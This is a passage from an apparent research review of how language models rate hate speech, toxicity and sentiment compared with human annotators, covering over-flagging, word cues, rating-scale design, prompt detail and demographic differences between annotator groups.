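Of Kotte's 500 tweets, 215 (43.0%) were hateful and 285 were not. Mistral missed about 11 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 172 others, so it labeled 75.2% of the tweets hateful. Qwen labeled 70.6% hateful. Zephyr labeled 43.0% hateful, the correct share, because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. Nearly a third of the tweets it flagged were not hateful.

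Zephyr's false alarms and missed cases cancel out only because of the share of these tweets that are hate speech. If that share were 5% and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label 26% of the tweets as hate speech. Better labelling can also make the estimated share less accurate. When Zephyr reasoned before answering, its missed-case rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, and the published figures imply that its false-alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22%. But its estimate of the share of hate speech rose from 43.0% to 47.0%, which was further from the true share.

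Researchers can make false alarms and missed cases equal in number by choosing a cut-off at which a model flags as many comments as the human labels do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online conversations, did this for several models on about 60,000 comments from Civil Comments, 7.5% of which were toxic according to the human labels. Claude Sonnet caught 38% of the toxic comments and flagged 5% of the rest, which works out to 46 missed cases and 46 false alarms per 1,000 comments. Because the cut-off was chosen to make the totals match, the match is not evidence that the individual labels are correct.

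Errors that cancel out across a whole collection may not cancel out within parts of it. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 to label interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts described their hopes for their children. The models' errors depended on the interviewee's characteristics. When this happens, a comparison between two groups can be wrong even if the overall total is right. Researchers can use a hand-labelled sample to correct such totals, but only if the error rates measured in the sample hold for the texts in question.

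### Older, larger and newer models

Early GPT models had a reputation for over-flagging. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, had GPT-3.5 judge offensive tweets, hate speech about Brexit, abuse of chatbots and sexism in Arabic. False alarms made up 91% to 100% of its errors. When the prompt was also in Arabic, the model labelled every Arabic text sexist.

The share of errors that are false alarms depends on how many of the texts are harmless, so it is a poor guide to whether a model tends to over-flag or under-flag. If nine texts in ten are harmless, a model that mislabels 10% of the harmless texts and 10% of the harmful ones will raise nine false alarms for every case it misses. GPT-3.5's figures are extreme enough that it probably did over-flag, but it is unclear by how much.

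*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on English and Spanish posts, each labelled by three people. On HateXplain, an English dataset of about 20,000 posts, a model called Nemo wrongly flagged 7,175 posts and missed 620 hateful ones. By contrast, Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged 691 and missed 2,794, and a small DeepSeek model wrongly flagged 447 and missed 2,896. The DeepSeek model is a retrained version of that Llama model, so their results are hardly independent.

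Llama's counts also conflict with the paper's reported Cohen's kappa of 0.03 between Llama and the majority of annotators. (Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) If the counts cover the whole dataset, they imply a kappa above 0.5. For Nemo, the counts imply about 0.30, close to the reported 0.34, so the finding that Nemo over-flags is more secure.

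Even Nemo's false alarms depend partly on how hate speech is defined. HateXplain's annotators could call a post normal, offensive or hateful, and Piot and colleagues counted the offensive posts as not hateful. The models got no definition of hate speech, so some of Nemo's 7,175 false alarms are probably posts that annotators had called offensive. The annotators also disagreed about 31% of the posts. If two of three annotators call a post harmless, a model that flags it raises a false alarm but agrees with the third annotator. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models do badly on texts that annotators disagree about and are often overconfident about them.

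GPT-5-mini, a more recent model, also produced more false alarms than missed cases. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared its labels with people's on texts written by language models. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and 270 harmless that people had labelled hateful. On a smaller set the counts were 58 and 19, again about three to one. The disagreement rate varied widely with the model that had written the text. In the smaller set, GPT-5-mini's labels differed from the annotators' on 36% of the texts by OPT, an older open model, but on none of those by GPT-5-nano.

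Models made the opposite error on Bengali social media posts in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), missing an average of 37 of the 46 posts that annotators had found hateful (80%). They also missed 75% of the sarcastic posts and called 46% of the positive and negative posts neutral. In each case the models defaulted to a label that marks the absence of the quality, such as "No" or "Neutral". Forty-six posts is a small sample, but an 80% miss rate is unlikely to be chance, and it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to over-rate.

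The ten recent models in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study had only small mean errors on toxicity. This suggests false-alarm rates like Mistral's 60% are due to small models or hard-to-classify tweets, and are not typical of language models in general. The study's test sentences were cleaner than real posts, though, so the comparison is only approximate.

Moderation systems also disagree with each other. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Most sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, often with a call to act against the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hostile sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's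 averaged 0.94.

Some of this spread comes from comparing different quantities. A moderation service returns its confidence that a text is hateful, while the general models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the text on a numerical scale. A service can return 95% confidence for a sentence that is only mildly hateful. The cut-offs also differ, with Mistral's service flagging texts that scored above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flagging those above about 0.40.

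Nobody had labelled the sentences by hand, so the study can't show which systems give ratings that are too high. Fasching and Lelkes have since begun comparing the systems with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### Words that trigger the label

Models may raise false alarms because they react to words that often appear in hateful texts, whatever the text as a whole means. Group names are obvious candidates. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), a study of implicit hate speech, concluded that the models of the time focused too much on sensitive groups, which made them over-sensitive.

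Fasching and Lelkes tested systems on friendly sentences. Most systems gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Perspective API and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. The high score is not clearly a mistake, because many people would object to praise for the Klan. Perspective API's average of 0.60 for friendly sentences about "stupid people" is a better example of a word raising the score despite the sentence's meaning.

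The systems also disagreed about sentences that praise a group but call it by a slur. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude gave the slur more weight, but not necessarily too much, since some readers would call such a sentence hateful however friendly the rest is.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared nine systems with human judgements on a similar problem. It used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community that the slur targets. In about 59% of the posts, the annotators judged that the writer was reclaiming the word as an expression of pride or friendship. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged all of these posts and nearly all the derogatory ones. The nine systems' agreement with the annotators, measured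 by kappa, was between -0.10 and 0.30.

This is strong evidence that WildGuard reacts to the slur, but it makes the fault look worse than it is. WildGuard is designed to check requests to chatbots, and it saw only the post, while the annotators had been told to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. Readers often need that information to judge a post. OpenAI's moderation service also made the opposite error, giving many derogatory posts a hate score close to zero, especially those with a slur against women. Most of the systems date from 2024.

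Profanity is easier to study, because a text can be profane without being hateful ("The fucking train is late again") or the reverse. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares all four combinations of profanity and hate. The table gives results for Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans texts from five small open models. The researchers also tested four of the models with a prompt that asked for reasoning. None of these runs included scored examples. The last column shows how often two annotators disagreed.

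| Text | Type of error | Models' error rate | Disagreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no profanity | false alarm | 2–4% | 4% |
| Harmless, with profanity | false alarm | 8–23% | 14% |
| Hateful, no profanity | missed case | 23–47% | 8% |
| Hateful, with profanity | missed case | 4–27% | 5% |

The models raised more false alarms on texts with profanity and generally missed fewer cases, as expected if they use profanity as a cue. But people also found harmless texts harder to judge when they contained profanity. Their disagreement rose by 10 percentage points, and the models' false-alarm rates rose by 6 to 20, so profanity affected some models no more than it affected people. The highest error rates in the table are for failing to flag hateful texts without profanity. Relying on profanity therefore produces errors in both directions, and the average error depends on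 how many texts of each kind a dataset contains.

Profane texts may differ from others in more than their swear words, so Ye and colleagues also edited English test sentences. When they masked the swear word in a harmless sentence, the models' accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. When they added a swear word to the end of a harmless sentence, accuracy fell a lot, especially for the larger models. These edits are better evidence that swear words cause the errors, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. However, an expletive after a neutral remark about a minority can make the remark sound hostile, in which case a changed verdict may be reasonable.

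Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. It reports that asking for reasoning often increases sensitivity to profanity, but the reasoning prompt told the models to check for profanity first. It also recommends the moderation model Llama Guard 3 as more robust. That was true for the English sentences, but in the other languages it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless profane texts, as many as any other model.

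Even an ordinary word can be a cue for false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" and 51% of those that contained it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Comments that use "you" many times are probably longer and more argumentative, but the human raters read the same kinds of comment and flagged only slightly more of them. All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments with "you".

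A cue can lead a model to over-flag content but account for few of its total errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for TikTok comments about immigration. The model over-flagged comments about border control, but these accounted for only about 3% of its disagreements with people.

### Describing a text and judging it

False alarms may also come from how the question is framed. Raters can be asked to describe a comment, by saying whether it contains obscene language, or to judge it, by saying whether it breaks a forum's rule against obscene language. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two questions get different answers, although logically the answers should match.

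The researchers wrote four simple codes of conduct, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features. One group of people, who did not see the code, marked which of these features were present in an image or text, and the researchers counted a violation if anyone marked any of them. Another group saw the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

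People who described the items produced more violations than people who applied the rule. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Wrong ticks adding up across features could account for part of this gap. If people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, and independently, about 14% of acceptable items will have at least one wrong tick. But this can't explain why people in the descriptive group also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people who had the rule in front of them.

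The second group's knowledge of the context doesn't fully explain the difference, because a gap remained even when the researchers told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether a comment was respectful. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, can hurt someone.

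The same effect appeared when the researchers trained small classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. The classifiers trained on descriptions raised more false alarms in all four settings.

If language models answer "Is this hate speech?" by checking for features, while annotators treat the question as an accusation, the same gap would appear as over-rating by the models. This is a conjecture, because Balagopalan and colleagues did not test language models. It could explain a modest excess of false alarms, but a gap of less than 8 points on comments is far too small to explain Mistral's 60% or Nemo's 7,175 posts. It also doesn't explain the missed cases in Bengali. A direct test would put both questions to the same model about the same comments, and compare each set of answers with those of people asked the same question.

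## Experiments that change the rating scale or the prompt

A model's score can differ from the human one because the model judges the text differently, or because it turns the same judgement into a different number. Researchers can tell these causes apart by having the model rate the same texts again with a different scale or instructions. In these experiments, centering a toxicity scale on zero makes models' scores too high. Other changes have smaller or less consistent effects.

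### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues had five models rate 1,700 sentences from American news articles for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 comments from Civil Comments for toxicity. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, each at its lowest reasoning level.

Every model used 16 scales. Half allowed only whole numbers and half allowed decimals. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and each length came in an ordinary version, such as 0 to 10, and a centred version, such as -5 to 5. The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. They also divided the range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted the texts that moved from one third to another.

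| What changed | Average change in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Ordinary or centred | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A single change of scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put about one text in five into a different category. The effect depended much more on the task than on the model. One change moved 8% to 10% of the film reviews into another category, 13% to 15% of the news sentences, and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity. For toxicity, switching between an ordinary and a centred scale had the largest effect.

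Some of this movement comes from rounding. If a model's scores are spread evenly over a 3-point scale that allows decimals, rounding them to whole numbers moves them by 0.125 on average, and the observed change was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding should move scores by only about 0.013, but the observed change was 0.078, so something else must also be moving them. Part of the cause may be chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Jo and colleagues do not report how far scores move when a model rates a text twice on the same scale. Chance would inflate all the figures, but it wouldn't explain why toxicity scores change most with centred scales.

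The figures so far also don't measure the direction of a change, because a rise of 0.1 counts the same as a fall of 0.1. To see whether a scale causes over-rating, one has to look at the resulting scores.

### When zero means "not toxic"

With decimals allowed, the models rated 12% to 22% of the comments highly toxic (in the top third) on ordinary scales and 47% to 52% on scales centred on 0. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treat 0 on a centred scale as "not toxic", although the instructions were to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity and a middle score to one where toxicity was present but unclear.

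A harmless comment that gets a 0 for this reason ends up at 0.5 after conversion, which is in the middle third. The extra comments in the top third must therefore have seemed at least somewhat toxic to the models. This would happen if a model used only the upper half of a centred scale. A comment that scores $t$ on an ordinary scale, after conversion, would then score

$$z = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

on the centred one. A mildly toxic comment would go from 0.4 to 0.7, and so from the middle third to the top.

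The choice of scale could reverse the apparent sign of the error. In this sample, 43% of the comments had human labels in the top third, so it must contain a far higher proportion of toxic comments than the full Civil Comments dataset. Compared with those labels, the models under-rated toxicity on the ordinary scales and slightly over-rated it on the centred ones. Neither conclusion is safe, because the labels do not measure severity.

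Vaugrante and Hagendorff offer a better comparison because their annotators rated severity. On the three ordinary scales (1 to 7, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), their models' mean errors on toxicity averaged 0.10 to 0.13 points, ignoring sign. On the scale from -3 to 3, the average was +0.31 points. That average is the same if signs are ignored, so nearly all 30 combinations of model and prompt must have over-rated toxicity on that scale. Changing the scale shifted the mean error by 0.19 points on average, but by only 0.07 when the researchers left out the scale from -3 to 3.

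A few misread scores would be enough to cause an error of this size. A 0 on the -3 to 3 scale becomes a 4 on the 1 to 7 scale, so if a model gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean "not toxic", the converted score is 3 points too high. If this happens to one sentence in ten and every other score is right, the mean error is +0.3. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff do not report how often this happened.

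The models can't have been using only the upper half of the scale all the time, though. If they had, their error on a sentence that people rated $h$ would have been $(7-h)/2$, or 1.5 points for a sentence in the middle of the scale. The average error was far smaller.

Mean errors on sentiment averaged 0.08 points in size on both the centred scale and the 1 to 7 scale. This fits better with models taking 0 to mean "nothing to report" than with models avoiding negative numbers. Avoiding negative numbers should have led them to over-rate sentiment on the centred scale too, whereas taking 0 to mean "nothing to report" should not distort sentiment scores, because a sentence with no sentiment does belong at 0.

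### People on centred scales

Survey researchers found a similar effect in people. *Rating Scales Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Some people answered on a scale from 0 to 10 and others on a scale from -5 to 5, both labelled from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. On the -5 to 5 scale, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, from -5 to 0. The average answer was 6.4 on the first scale and 7.3 on the second, after conversion to the 0 to 10 scale.

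Schwarz and colleagues argue that the numbers on a rating scale change what its labels mean, although people may also dislike giving themselves a negative score. For example, "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 but failure next to a -5. To test this, they told 22 students how another person had rated their own satisfaction with their health. Some students heard that the person had chosen 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and others heard -4 on a scale from -5 to 5, which is the same position. The first group guessed that the person had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month, and the second group guessed 2.2 times. The sample is tiny, but the students had no reason to flatter a stranger, so the result supports the idea that the numbers change the labels' meaning.

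Toxicity is also one-ended, and its opposite is hard to name. A model that rates a harmless comment 0 on a centred scale may be making the same inference as the people in these surveys, perhaps because it learned from text that people wrote.

Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) found the same upward shift when they numbered a seven-point scale from -3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) reports that the shift appeared with both one-ended and two-ended labels. But Bottoni and Aizpurua found a downward shift in their own experiment, in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Average answers to all five questions were lower on the scale centred on zero than on the 0 to 10 scale. When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a number below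 the midpoint on the centred scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale.

Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that the negative numbers suited a subject that people already saw as bleak. Alternatively, a minus sign next to "extremely negative" may only repeat the label's meaning, and so not mislead people. That explanation would not account for the earlier upward shifts on two-ended scales, so the evidence on those scales is mixed. The reported experiments agree on one-ended labels, the kind that toxicity scales use.

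The models' error of +0.31 comes from comparing their ratings on a centred scale with people's ratings on a 1 to 7 scale, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff had all their annotators use. If the annotators had also used the centred scale, their ratings might have been higher and the gap smaller.

### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 or 100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed on all three. The items came from six datasets, including ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which, like alpha, falls if one side scores consistently higher.

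| Scale | Agreement, all items | Mean absolute error, all items | Mean absolute error, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% of the scale | 13.0% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 15.2% |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall, but the differences are small for a sample of only 150 items, 25 of which are about toxicity. Some of the difference may also come from the human raters, because the six men agreed with each other less on the 0 to 10 scale (0.84) than on the other two (about 0.90), while the women's agreement hardly changed. The published errors are unsigned, so we can't tell from them whether any of the scales led to over-rating.

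Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors on finer scales. The mean absolute error, averaged over sentiment and toxicity, was 0.44 points on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 on the two seven-point scales. Rounding is the likely reason, because the average of ten or fifteen annotators' ratings is usually a fraction, such as 2.6, which a model can't match if it may only return whole numbers. Li and colleagues removed this difference by allowing decimals on every scale.

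On ToxiGen, each model's scores also correlated strongly across scales, at 0.95 on average. This seems to conflict with Jo and colleagues' finding that toxicity is the quality most sensitive to the scale. Part of the explanation is that none of the three scales here had negative numbers. The measures also differ. A correlation can stay high when many scores move slightly, as long as the texts differ a lot, but a small move is enough to push a text near a boundary into another category.

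### A pull towards the middle and a floor at the bottom

Even on an ordinary scale, a model could over-rate harmless text without any preference for high numbers. Suppose that it avoids extreme scores, so that each of its scores is closer to the midpoint $c$ than the human score $h$ is. If it keeps only a fraction $b$ of the distance, with $b$ between 0 and 1, its score is

$$m = c + b(h-c)$$

and its error is

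$$e = m - h = (1-b)(c-h)$$

The error is positive for every text that people rated below the midpoint and negative for every text they rated above it. On a scale from 1 to 7, $c$ is 4. If $b$ is 0.9, a harmless text that people rated 1 gets 1.3, an error of +0.3, and a text they rated 7 gets 6.7, an error of -0.3.

Random errors can have a similar effect because a scale has a lowest point. Suppose that a model's scores for a harmless text vary around the correct value of 1, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The scale has no numbers below 1, so all the scores that should have been lower become 1, while the high ones stay as they are. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the average error is

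$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, that is again +0.3. The effect shrinks quickly as the correct score rises above the floor. At one standard deviation above the floor, the average error is only $0.08\,\sigma$.

The next table compares these two effects with the misreading of a centred scale. The numbers are chosen so that each effect over-rates a harmless text by 0.3 points on average. For the centred scale, this means one time in ten the model uses only the upper half of the scale.

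| Human score | Pull to the middle ($b=0.9$) | Random error at the ends ($\sigma=0.75$) | Centred scale misread one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 6 | -0.20 | -0.03 | +0.05 |
| 7 | -0.30 | -0.30 | 0 |

On a collection of mostly harmless comments, all three would produce a mean error above zero. On film reviews split evenly between positive and negative, a pull to the middle and random error would produce almost none, because the errors at the two ends of the scale cancel. A researcher could therefore find that a model over-rates toxicity but not sentiment, and attribute this to caution about harmful language when the real cause is the mix of texts. Plotting the error against the human score would help distinguish these cases.

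People's random errors at the floor of the scale can also only raise their ratings. If one annotator in fifteen carelessly gives a harmless sentence a 4 and the rest give it a 1, the human average is 1.2, and a model that correctly returns 1 has an error of -0.2. Random error at the floor therefore makes a model over-rate only if it raises the model's average rating more than it raises people's.

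### Whether models avoid extreme scores

Psychologists call a pull towards the middle of a scale "central tendency", and the clearest report of it in models comes from medicine. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score 597 drawings from a dementia test in which patients draw a clock face. Clinical staff had scored the drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings at each score.

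GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 3 of those 100 drawings a 5. Every error at the ends of a scale is towards the middle, so these counts need to be compared with another rater's. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image classifier they had trained on human scores. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the classifier on 25.6%. But GPT-5 was also less accurate overall, with a mean absolute error of 0.67 points against the classifier's 0.52, which may account for much of the gap.

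They also fitted a line to each rater's scores. The slope of this line corresponds to $b$ in the formula above. GPT-5's slope was 0.05 lower than the classifier's. On a toxicity scale from 1 to 7, a difference of that size would add 0.15 points to the score of a harmless text. The effect was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5 gave the top score, 5, to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 that people had scored 5. They conclude that the model can give top scores but tends not to when a drawing deserves one. These counts fit at least as well with the explanation that the model can't tell a 4 from a 5.

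The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. Adding 30 scored examples, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings and from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5%. So scored examples reduced the model's tendency to give middle scores but did not remove it, and caution about medical language does not seem to be the cause.

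Results for text are less consistent. In *StereoTales* (2026), models and people rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. Individual models avoided the top score of 5, as central tendency predicts. But the models' average ratings covered a wider range than the human averages. People disagreed more than models did, and averaging ratings from people who disagree moves the score towards the middle. A model can therefore avoid the top score and still give ratings more extreme than the human reference scores.

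Jo and colleagues found a similar pattern in film reviews. Models put 8% to 27% of the reviews in the middle third of the sentiment range, depending on the rating scale. The human labels, each an average over 20 people, fell there somewhat more often. For political leaning, the models put 44% to 67% of sentences in the middle third, where only 19% of the labels fell. This is weak evidence of central tendency because the labels describe the news outlet, and many sentences from a partisan outlet have no political leaning of their own. The prompt also instructed the models to choose the neutral midpoint when the evidence was missing or unclear.

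Scores for scientific papers are clearer evidence against central tendency. *PRAIB* (2026) compares five models with human peer reviewers on a scale from 1 to 10. Nearly two thirds of the human scores were 3, 5 or 6, and under 3% were at the extremes (1, 2, 9 or 10). All five models gave far fewer scores from 3 to 6 than people did, and more 7s and 8s. A pull towards the midpoint of 5.5 would have left the average almost unchanged, because the human scores were already close to that midpoint.

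Models may favour scores away from the middle of the scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes work by Licht and colleagues (2025) on political texts, in which models' scores clustered around a few values. Jo and colleagues also saw scores pile up on whole numbers and on the midpoint. The formula for the error still works if $c$ is a favoured score instead of the midpoint. With a $c$ of 7 or 8, a model over-rates most papers, and with a low $c$ it under-rates good essays. But if researchers choose $c$ after seeing the scores, the formula can describe almost any error, so it explains very little.

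Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data suggest that these effects are small in recent models. The mean errors on the ordinary scales were small, and their sign usually differed between models. If all ten models had a strong pull to the middle or large random errors, nearly all of them should have over-rated the least toxic sentences, and most would have a positive mean error on a collection with many such sentences. The error could still be bigger on a collection with a larger share of harmless text.

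Reversing the scale would be a good test of whether a model's ratings tend toward the middle of the scale or toward high numbers. A researcher could ask the model to rate how civil a comment is, with 7 for completely civil, as well as how toxic it is. A model that tends toward the middle would rate harmless comments too low on civility and too high on toxicity. A model that tends toward high numbers should not rate them too low on civility.

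### More detailed prompts

The results of the two main experiments seem to conflict on whether better instructions help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the average size of the mean error on toxicity fell from 0.21 points with a bare question to 0.12 with a long prompt. Jo and colleagues found that adding a rubric (a list of criteria with descriptions) had almost no effect on how much scores depended on the scale, with both measures of this sensitivity changing by less than 0.01.

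Most of the improvement in the first experiment came from the centred scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff give the average size of the error with and without that scale. Because the four scales have equal weight, the figure for the centred scale alone can be calculated from these averages. The last column of the table shows the results, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

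| Prompt | All four scales | Without -3 to 3 | -3 to 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Short, with three scored examples | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Long | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The long prompt cut the error on the centred scale by almost two thirds, but on the other scales it did no better on average than the short one. Scores for single sentences did improve. Between the bare question and the long prompt, the mean absolute error fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment.

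The long prompt in the first experiment explained what the points on the scale meant and added scoring principles, steps to follow and more examples. The rubric in the second experiment instead broke toxicity down into hostile language, attacks on someone's identity, insults, profanity and threats. The model had to score each of these and then the whole text, all on the same scale. The rubric didn't change the instructions about the scale. If the trouble with a centred scale is that models take 0 to mean "not toxic", explaining the numbers should help, but a better definition of toxicity shouldn't help much.

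Jo and colleagues also found that switching between an ordinary and a centred scale changed the category of 24.4% of texts when decimals were allowed and 16.3% when they were not, averaged over the three tasks. The prompt described only the bottom, middle and top of the decimal scales, but on the longer whole-number scales it also labelled levels in between, such as "slightly toxic". The extra labels may have made the categories more consistent, although the scales also differed in how finely a model could answer.

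The long prompt may also have worked because of its examples. These came from sentences that the same annotators had rated, so they showed the models how those people used the scale. The short prompt also had examples, including a harmless sentence at the bottom of the scale, but most of the error remained. An experiment could test which part matters by giving the models every combination of a description of each point on the scale, a rubric and a set of scored examples.

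More detail in the prompt does not always bring scores closer to human ones. The rubric for political leaning slightly lowered agreement with the labels for every model on every scale. Detail can also change the direction of the errors. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models mark exam-style answers as correct or incorrect, accuracy was 96.6% with the bare prompt and 96.0% with the long one. But the number of wrong answers accepted fell from about 330 to 249, while the number of right answers rejected rose from about 76 to 226, so wrong answers accepted fell from 81% of all errors to 52%. The long prompt told the models that one critical error made an entire answer false, which probably made them stricter.

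Giving models more time to reason made little difference in either experiment. It did not affect how accurately or leniently they marked the exam-style answers. In the scale experiment, some texts changed category when the scale switched between ordinary and centred. More reasoning lowered the share of these texts by 2.6 percentage points for the three open models, a small improvement given that about 40% of texts changed category for toxicity at the lowest level of reasoning.

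## Whose ratings the models match: age, race, gender and group membership

This report has so far compared models' scores with the average rating from everyone who rated a text. If researchers know each annotator's age, race or gender, they can average each group's ratings separately and see which group a model's scores come closest to. Studies that have done this, mostly with American annotators, have reached different conclusions about whether models match some groups better than others. Few report whether a model rated texts higher or lower than a group did, although readers can sometimes work this out from the studies' figures.

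### One score, two errors

Suppose five people under 35 give a comment an average offensiveness rating of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, five people over 50 give it 3.0, and a model gives it 2.4. The model's rating is 0.8 points too high by the younger group's standard and 0.6 points too low by the older group's. Against the average of all ten people, its error is only +0.1. A study that measures only distance would show that the model is closer to the older annotators, but not that the two errors are in opposite directions.

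Over many texts, let $\bar m$ be the model's average score and $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ the average ratings of two groups that rated the same texts. The difference between the model's mean errors is

$$\bar e_A - \bar e_B = (\bar m - \bar h_A) - (\bar m - \bar h_B) = \bar h_B - \bar h_A$$

A model's scores cancel out when its mean error against one group's ratings is subtracted from its mean error against another's. If one group rates the same texts 0.2 points higher on average than another, every model's mean error is 0.2 points lower against the first group's ratings.

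Much of this research uses POPQUORN, the dataset that Pei and Jurgens released in 2023. It holds 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, whom they recruited to resemble the US population. Two parts of it matter here: 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and 3,718 workplace emails rated for politeness, both from 1 to 5. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, give these group averages:

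| | White | Black | Asian | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 1.87 | 2.10 | 1.91 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Politeness | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.32 | 3.31 |

Any model's mean error on offensiveness should therefore be about 0.23 points lower when measured against Black annotators' ratings than against White annotators' ratings. This figure is approximate because Black annotators rated only 1,003 of the comments. The difference is nearly 6% of the scale, about twice the typical mean error on toxicity in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. A model that slightly over-rates offensiveness by White annotators' standard could easily under-rate it by Black annotators' standard. It makes little difference whether the model is compared with men's or women's ratings.

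### Are models closer to White annotators?

Sun and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, rate the POPQUORN texts, and measured the distance between each score and each group's average for that text. On politeness, all nine were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, by 0.07 to 0.27 points. On offensiveness, six were significantly closer to White than to Black annotators, two showed no clear difference, and one was closer to Black annotators. Five models were closer to women than to men on politeness, but by less than 0.07 points.

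A general tendency to score too high or too low can't explain the politeness result. White annotators' average rating lies between those of the other two groups, so a model that scored too high would tend to move towards Black annotators, and one that scored too low towards Asian annotators.

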